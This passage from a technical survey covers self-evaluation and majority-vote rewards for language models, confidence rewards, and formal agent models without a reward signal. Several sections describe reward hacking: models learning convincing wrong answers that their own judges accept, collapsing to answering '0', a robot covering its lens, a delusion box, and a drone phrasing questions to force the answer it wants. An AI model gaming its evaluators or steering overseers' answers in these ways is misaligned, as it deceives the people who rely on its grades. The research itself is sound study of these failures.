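Self-evaluation has also improved language models, usually in set-ups that don't reward the model for giving high grades. In an early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model score its own candidate answers one at a time, then trained it on the results. The model learned to write answers that it would rate highly.

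When the same weights produce both the answers and the scores, training can change the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) avoids this in a baseline variant. A frozen copy of the original model, Qwen3.5-9B, judges the answers, and identical answers to a question get identical rewards. The policy can then raise its reward only by finding answers the frozen judge prefers.

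A model's own judgements can train it almost as well as those of a much larger model. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own judgements, and it scored only slightly below versions trained with larger judges, including Qwen3-30B, on four benchmarks of open-ended medical, scientific and research questions.

But a judge can accept an answer that is wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve school mathematics problems and judge its own solutions without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used a training method called DPO to make accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same method and data, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate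 did not rise comparably.

The model had learned to write more convincing mistakes. The original judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The rate also rose for other judges, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 44% to 55% for a panel of three models from different families that accepted an answer only if all three agreed.

Zhou also derives how large the gap between acceptance and accuracy can be. If a is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

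acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) f − a m

The gap between the model's grades for itself and its accuracy, a, can't exceed 1 − a. An accuracy of 20% therefore allows a gap of up to 80 percentage points, and the observed gap was about 74. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap was about 9 to 12 points.

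Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, compared with 72% when it was only instructed to recompute the solution. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Training with this kind of judge prevented the problem from developing.

The improvement depended on the judge being able to solve the problems. On questions the policy got wrong, the judge's own answer was right about 93% of the time. This advantage is unusually large for a judge the same size as the policy, and it exists because Zhou prevented the policy from reasoning. The test is therefore weaker evidence about problems that neither model can solve.

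A judge can do without that advantage if answers are easy to check. In the game Countdown, a player has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Finding the expression can be hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts in this game. These models became more accurate than models rewarded for confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable as the policy produced wrong answers that the judge accepted, but their reliability recovered while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version of the same model learned with only one of two judging prompts.

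### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also evaluate itself without writing a verdict. In TTRL, a method Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers the same question many times. Each response gets a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. TTRL can train on unlabelled test questions because it can compute this reward without knowing the correct answers.

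Suppose 10 of 16 responses give the answer 12 and the other six give 14. If each response with the majority answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average reward is 0.625. A common learning rule, GRPO, subtracts this average from each reward, so it reinforces the responses that give 12 with a weight of 0.375 and discourages the others with a weight of −0.625. If the correct answer is 14, training makes the model more likely to get this question wrong.

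Yet the method can work well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result for TTRL in which the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. If voting only made the model more likely to give the answers it already gave most often, its majority answers should not have improved this much.

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the learning rule, which adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In typical batches, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch they examined in detail, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them.

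Wrong votes matter mainly if they push in a common direction. If each push has length 1, 100 pushes in unrelated directions typically add up to a length of about 10, while 100 in the same direction add up to 100. Correct votes share part of their direction, so in a large batch they outweigh unrelated mistakes.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the expected update under different rewards with the expected update under correct labels. They measured agreement by the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. They applied all the rewards to the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

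| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Cosine with correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct labels, flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct labels, flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The value above 1 is a sampling error in the estimate. Flipping by length rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest incorrect ones. It made as many mistakes as random flipping did in the 20% case, but these mistakes favoured shorter responses on every question, which ruined the update.

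Training with voting raised the accuracy of single responses almost as much as training with correct labels, but it raised the accuracy of the majority answer much less. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single response from Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with voting and 26.2 with correct labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 responses had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct labels. Voting therefore taught the model mainly to give its majority answer more consistently.

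These training runs used a single Qwen model, and other studies have found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested voting on several models and found a lasting improvement only in Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. Llama-3.2-3B did learn from votes after they trained it further on mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning. Voting seems to work only when a model's majority answers are already fairly good.

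### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the model's confidence as the reward. A language model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, and averages the result over the response:

r = (1/T) Σ D(U ‖ pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, pₜ is the model's distribution over the token at position t, U is the uniform distribution, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. With two possible tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% score 0, 90% and 10% score 0.51, and 99% and 1% score 1.61. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

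The model does not write this number but can raise it on every question by becoming more certain. Wilson and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.90 between Intuitor's expected update and the correct one, clearly below the value for majority voting. They attribute the difference to a preference for confident responses that is the same on all questions, so larger batches can't average it out.

The gains on programming problems were brief. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four confidence rewards, including Intuitor's, and compared them with rewards from running the code against tests. The model trained with the best confidence reward reached 16.6% accuracy after 30 steps and then stopped improving. With test-based rewards, accuracy rose more steadily, reaching 15.4% after 100 steps. With Intuitor's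 reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

By step 100, responses from the models trained for confidence had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. With test-based rewards, responses were still about 5,300 tokens long. The shorter responses earned higher confidence scores but left out most of the reasoning.

How training fails depends on the reward formula. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards based on average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Intuitor's reward was among the slowest to fail in their mathematics experiments, but it was the worst of the four rewards on code. Rahman and colleagues saw it collapse in every setting they tried.

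### When training continues

Training on majority votes can collapse too. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of mathematics problems. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on separate test problems for all three sets. On two of them, it matched training with correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, the model reached about 75% of the final performance achieved by training with correct answers, then deteriorated while the voting reward suddenly jumped.

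After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal for the voting reward. If a model always answers "0", its answer always matches the majority vote and earns a reward of 1.

Majority voting therefore has a counterpart to a_w, but a single response can't make use of it. If one response out of 32 is "0" and the others are "12", the "0" gets no reward. The model reaches the perfect score only after most of its responses to a question have changed together. In the self-grading MDP, a single grade of 1 gets the full reward, so the learning rule can reinforce it from the first time the model writes it. This difference probably explains why a model can learn something useful from majority voting before the method fails.

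He and colleagues describe how votes concentrate on one answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives its current majority answer. If training fully optimised the voting reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 under this kind of reward, even if that answer is wrong.

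These proofs cover one question at a time, so they leave out the effect that Wilson and colleagues measured. That effect also appeared when He and colleagues used a confidence reward. They trained a model separately on each of six problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Becoming more certain can therefore help a model on some questions while reinforcing its mistakes on others.

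How long the benefit lasts varies widely. Batches differ in size, so the table also gives the approximate number of questions processed, including repeats, calculated from the batch sizes or the number of passes through the data.

| Study | Reward and task | Steps | Questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Low uncertainty, code | 30 | 1,900 | Peak, no later gains |
| Wilson and colleagues | Votes, mathematics | 20 | 5,100 | Still improved at the end |
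| Shafayat and colleagues | Votes, mathematics | 400–600 | 6,400–9,600 | Peak, then collapse |
| Rahman and colleagues | Votes, science | 500 | 32,000 | Early gains, then collapse |
| He and colleagues | Votes, mathematics | 1,000 | 70,000 | Collapse despite careful tuning |

Wilson and colleagues got their favourable results from a run that ended before reaching the number of questions at which Shafayat and colleagues saw performance peak. They also found early signs of trouble. Over nine steps, errors from voting accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have, though much more slowly than the useful part of the updates. They expect voting to fail if training repeats the same questions long enough for these errors to build up.

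Small sets of questions are a partial exception. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest this is because, on a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to each question every time. All responses to a question then earn the same reward, so the learning rule has nothing to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's responses disagree, and the model can make them all agree by answering "0" to everything.

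Freezing the votes removes that shortcut. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question and used those answers as fixed labels, so always answering "0" no longer earned much reward. Training was more stable than with fresh votes, and the model performed about as well. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that frozen labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but delivered much less of the correct update. The two findings are compatible if the model learns more from fresh votes at first but frozen votes are safer in a long run.

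Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training on only the easiest third of the questions, which they could identify by how strongly the original model's votes agreed. The simplest remedy was to stop training before the collapse. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so correct answers to 1% of the questions were enough to find a good stopping point. The voting reward kept rising as accuracy fell, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

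## Formal models without a separate reward signal

A language model that is rewarded according to its own grades or votes on its answers can raise its reward without answering any better. One response is to stop sending the agent a reward. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* starts from a POMDP, removes the reward function and the discount factor, and adds internal states such as memories. The agent chooses its actions with a utility function, which can score states of the environment (for a machine that makes paperclips), observations (for a game player that wants to see a high score), internal states (for a person who only wants to be happy) or actions (for a robot whose only goal is to twitch).

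Every POMDP has a counterpart of this kind with the same optimal behaviour. The counterpart's internal state is the belief state, and its utility function copies the POMDP's reward function. The agent doesn't have to receive a number at each step, and nothing outside it has to compute one, so the model doesn't need the second and third assumptions.

### Scoring whole histories

Daniel Dewey proposed an agent without a separate reward signal in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Its utility function assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. In effect, this moves Legg and Hutter's goal system into the agent.

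*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this weakens the motive to tamper. If an agent aims for a high output from a box that issues rewards, it has a reason to break into the box. If the agent instead uses the box to score the predicted outcome of each plan before acting, the box is still intact and gives a low score to a plan to break into it. This is the remedy for reward function tampering described earlier.

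A utility function of this kind has the same gap. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that the function takes as input only what the agent can see, so a cleaning robot that counts clean images will still cover its lens. The history does include the robot's actions, so a designer could give a low score to every history in which the robot covers the lens, but the designer would have to foresee that trick and every other way of faking an image.

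The model by itself rules out no behaviour. Any agent maximises the utility function U that is 1 for histories in which every action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 for all others. Some utility function therefore makes covering the lens optimal, and whether it is optimal in a given case depends on the function the designer chooses.

Dewey's answer is to let the agent learn the function. It starts with a pool of candidates and gives a possible future history h the value

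V(h) = Σ P(U | h) U(h)

where P(U | h) is the probability that the agent would assign to candidate U after seeing h. *Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at home or at work. Say that both are equally likely to be right, and that a correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Guessing is then worth 0.5. Asking first is worth 1, because the drone will know the right function by the time it delivers. If it scored every future with its present probabilities, each delivery would still be worth 0.5 after the answer, and asking would look useless. A value learner therefore has to take into account what it will later believe about the right values.

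This can give the drone a reason to influence what it learns. Suppose the sandwich gets cold on the way to the house, so a correct delivery there is worth only 0.8. Asking a neutral question is then worth 0.9 on average. Phrasing the question so that the person always answers "work" is worth 1 if the drone takes the answer at face value. A drone that reasoned correctly would recognize that a forced answer is no evidence, and would value this plan at only 0.5. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when some types of agents have this problem and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

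*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that many different values fit any given behaviour, so even honest evidence can mislead. In its example, Ben picks a can of anchovies in a store, but he may like anchovies or may be shopping for a friend. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that correctly locates value in people might still want to change those people, for instance with a drug that makes them care only about the drug.

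### Scoring the agent's model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, favouring short models that fit the history well. It then scores what the model implies about the world:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here q is the most probable model given the history h, and z runs over the hidden events that could have happened in that model. The function u_q scores each possibility, and the sum weights each score by the probability of that possibility.

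The robot in the earlier example can spend a single step either cleaning a dirty room or covering its lens. If its model is correct, the model predicts that covering the lens will leave the dirt in place. The robot's expected score is then 0.8 for cleaning and 0 for covering, which are the scores the designer intended.

Hibbard tested the idea on paper with the delusion box, which lets an agent write its own observations. In the simpler of two examples, the environment contains a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. At every step the agent guesses the next value, and a correct guess is worth 1. An agent that watches the variable can be certain of three guesses out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the box instead, it soon no longer knows the variable's value and averages 0.5. The agent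 therefore chooses not to use the box.

The agent first has to learn that the variable differs from its observation of the variable. It can learn this by writing a false value for a step or two and then stopping. The observation then returns to its earlier value, so something outside the box must have stored that value.

The example works because the utility depends on being right about the world, which requires continued observation. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent with a perfect model of a deterministic environment would no longer need observations. Such an agent wouldn't gain anything from the box either. The paper gives two examples but no general proof that model-based agents avoid deluding themselves.

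Hibbard does prove that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function, whether or not the function uses a model. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that switching to a new program is strictly better than keeping the old one, as measured by the present utility function.
2. Then the new program must be strictly better after at least one possible next observation.
3. The present function gives the history up to that point the same score under both programs, so the advantage must come from what the new program does next.
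4. But the old program already chooses the best next step by that same function, including any change of program. The new program cannot do better.

The proof assumes that the agent changes its program only for a strict gain and that the environment can't read or alter the program. Ring and Orseau's second model violates the last assumption.

A drawback of Hibbard's approach is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function has to describe things that the designer hopes the model will contain. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find parts of its model that match "John Smith" and his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. A false match would be worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong thing with full confidence. Kosoy's replacement for the reward function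 avoids such matching by scoring only predictions of observations.

### Preferences over observations in active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, goes further and makes observations do all the work. The agent has a model of how hidden states produce observations, and a distribution C(o) that expresses its preferences. The more it prefers an observation o, the higher C(o) is, as if the agent expected to see what it wants to see. It chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy, which for one step is

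G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[D(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))]

Both averages are over the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The first term is small when the plan leads to preferred observations. In the second term, q(s | π) is the agent's belief about the hidden state before the observation and q(s | o, π) is its belief afterwards. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the average measures how much the agent expects to learn. Because of the minus sign, expecting to learn more lowers G. For longer plans, the agent adds the terms for each step.

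This drops the first assumption, since the same observation both informs the agent and is used to evaluate it. It also drops the fourth, because the score depends on the agent's beliefs, as rewards for certainty do.

Suppose the cleaning robot gives the room a 50% chance of being clean and prefers clean images to dirty ones by 9 to 1, so that C is 0.9 and 0.1. Its camera is right 80% of the time, and sweeping carries no penalty. If the robot sweeps, the room is certain to be clean, so the image adds no information about it, and G is 0.54. If the robot waits, the information it expects to gain lowers G by 0.19, but it has only a 47% chance of seeing a clean image, and G is 1.08. The robot sweeps because that gives the lower G. If it preferred clean images by less than about 1.8 to 1, it would wait.

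If each observation has a reward r(o), and C(o) is proportional to e^(βr(o)), where β sets the strength of the preferences, then the first term equals −β times the expected reward, plus a constant. Minimising G is therefore the same as maximising expected reward if every plan brings equal information, or if β is large enough for the reward to outweigh any difference in information. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can change the best plan in active inference because it makes information relatively less valuable.

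The difference remains even with a perfect camera. Suppose the robot sees a clean room that would turn dirty with probability 0.1 if the robot waited. Waiting would produce clean images 90% of the time, which matches C exactly, so G is 0. Sweeping would guarantee a clean image, but its G is 0.11. Sweeping has the higher expected reward, but the robot waits because the second term favours plans whose results the agent can't predict. It would sweep only if it preferred clean images to dirty ones by more than about 26 to 1.

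The standard version of active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, so it ignores the advantage of choosing later actions based on what the agent observes first. Even with very strong preferences, it is only guaranteed to agree with a reward maximiser when planning one step ahead. A recursive version called sophisticated inference accounts for these later choices and can match the reward maximiser over any finite number of steps.

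The designer still has to choose C, including its strength, and the robot can still satisfy preferences over images without cleaning the room. A covered lens always registers as a clean room. In the first example, covering the lens therefore gives a G of 0.11, below the 0.54 for sweeping, so the robot covers its lens. The desire for information does not prevent this, since sweeping wouldn't teach the robot anything either. Preferences over hidden states would help, but then the designer has to say which states in the agent's model are good, as Hibbard does.

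### Agents inside their environment

All of these models separate the agent from its environment, with actions passing one way and observations the other. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. They compare them to a person playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about their own brain as part of the game. An embedded agent has no such fixed channels. It is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of parts, and can reason about and change itself.

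For an embedded agent, the third and fifth assumptions have little meaning. Calling the evaluator "outside" requires a boundary between the agent and its environment, and so does separating the agent's work on the task from its interference with the evaluator. Demski and Garrabrant's article surveys the problems that arise without this boundary, and one of the first is that choosing the best action is no longer well defined. The article does not propose a replacement for the reward signal.

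A dualistic agent treats the environment as a function from actions to results. It computes the result of each action and picks the action with the best one. An embedded agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, which the agent may be able to predict. If the agent is certain that it won't take an action, it assigns that action probability 0, and the usual formula for the action's expected result divides zero by zero.

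An agent that chooses by proving what its actions would yield can take the worse option. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own program. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "taking the $5 yields x, and taking the $10 yields y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0. If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. P would then be true, because in logic a claim about what follows from taking the $10 counts as true if the agent never takes it. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can prove the statement itself. So given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

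The parts of an agent can also work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately crude design in which one part tries to form accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first. This tampering needs no outside signal, and it would defeat a utility function computed from the agent's model, because the model would be false.

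Dualistic models remain useful where the boundary between agent and environment roughly holds, as it does for a program playing chess. Embedded agency is a list of open problems, and nobody can yet derive a best policy from it.

### Which goals a reward can express

Defenders of reward can reply that all these agents have goals, and that a reward is a convenient way to write a goal down. The reward hypothesis makes the general claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a received number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, establishes exactly when the hypothesis is true.

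They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time on, the goal always favours the histories it produces. The first four conditions on these preferences are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the goal favours one of them or is indifferent.
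- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms are enough for a utility function u over histories. They also yield a reward, defined as the change in utility from the latest step, but that reward can depend on everything that has happened before. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. When the same step t is added to the front of two histories A and B, this axiom requires the difference in value between them to be multiplied by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. For example, if A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, adding a first step with γ = 0.9 must reduce the difference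 from 6 to 5.4, whatever A and B contain.

The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t·h is the history that begins with t and continues with h. The discount factor may differ from step to step, so the result covers discounted sums, plain totals and average rewards.

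A simple goal violates the fifth axiom. A robot passes through the kitchen and then the hall, and its owner wants it to mop exactly one of them, so that there is always a dry floor to stand on. Let k₁ and k₀ be the rewards in the kitchen with and without mopping, and h₁ and h₀ the same for the hall. The two good plans earn k₁ + h₀ and k₀ + h₁, while the two bad ones earn k₁ + h₁ and k₀ + h₀. Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of rewards makes both good plans earn more than both bad ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward can express a given task and construct one if it can. In this example, a reward can express the goal if the state records whether the robot has mopped the kitchen.

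Other goals violate the older axioms in ways that adding memory can't fully fix. Suppose a robot should clean as many rooms as possible while keeping its average energy use within a limit. Plan A cleans one room and uses exactly the limit. Plan B cleans three rooms but exceeds the limit by one unit, so A is better. If each plan is mixed half and half with a third plan that cleans nothing and uses one unit less than the limit, both mixtures stay within the limit on average. The mixture with B is now better because it cleans more rooms, and the independence axiom forbids this reversal.

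Risk aversion causes a similar problem. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the goal subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance, the best policy is to choose whichever number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues trace this problem to the fifth axiom and note that a larger state solves it. The larger state reproduces the best behaviour in this case, but the goal also violates independence, because it ranks a certain 2 above a certain 1 but ranks a coin toss between the two below a certain 1.

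The theorem treats reward as a summary of preferences and does not specify who computes or receives it. The mathematics is the same in the "subjective" and "objective" cases. In the subjective case, the preferences are the agent's own, and the reward is either part of the agent's observation or computable from it. In the objective case, a designer scores the agent from separate observations, as described earlier. The designer may send rewards and discount factors separately or combine them in advance.

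The theorem shows that a suitable numerical reward exists for goals that obey the axioms, but not that the agent will receive it unaltered. It therefore can't establish whether the separation between observations and rewards holds.

### Reward as one language among several

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues accept the theorem and use it to argue for caution. Anyone who expresses a goal as a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms, whether or not it does. Completeness, the most doubtful axiom, requires an agent to prefer one of any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, or to be indifferent between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some values can be compared only in a specified respect, just as a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in a respect such as length or mass. An agent with two such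 values might neither prefer one of two plans nor be indifferent between them.

The other two "dogmas" concern the agent more than the reward. One is the environment spotlight, which has left the field with a standard model of a problem, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. The other is treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning. Abel and colleagues want to drop both, but on reward they only recommend knowing its limits and being open to other ways of describing goals. A designer can accept this advice and still use rewards wherever the axioms are plausible.

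Two of the three authors, Abel and Ho, have since developed the point in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). They compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Two reward functions have the same meaning if they rank all policies in the same order, just as two differently worded sentences can describe the same event.

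Some changes to a reward preserve its meaning in this sense, but others do not. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might also reward themselves each day they beat the previous day's time. If slower days carry no penalty, the best plan is to alternate between getting slower and getting faster forever. An extra reward preserves the meaning if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, because the intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum. The fall in drive has this form except that it lacks the factor γ, which is why discounting changed which paths it favoured.

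Abel and Ho also compare reward with other languages for goals. Limits on average costs, strict priorities among several goals and formulas about the order of events can all express goals that a Markov reward can't. However, dynamic programming works well with Markov rewards and can't be used with strict priorities. An extension by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) covers goals such as keeping the return within a given range. It lets the agent's decisions depend on a running record of the rewards it has received, so the agent has to observe its rewards or be able to work them out.
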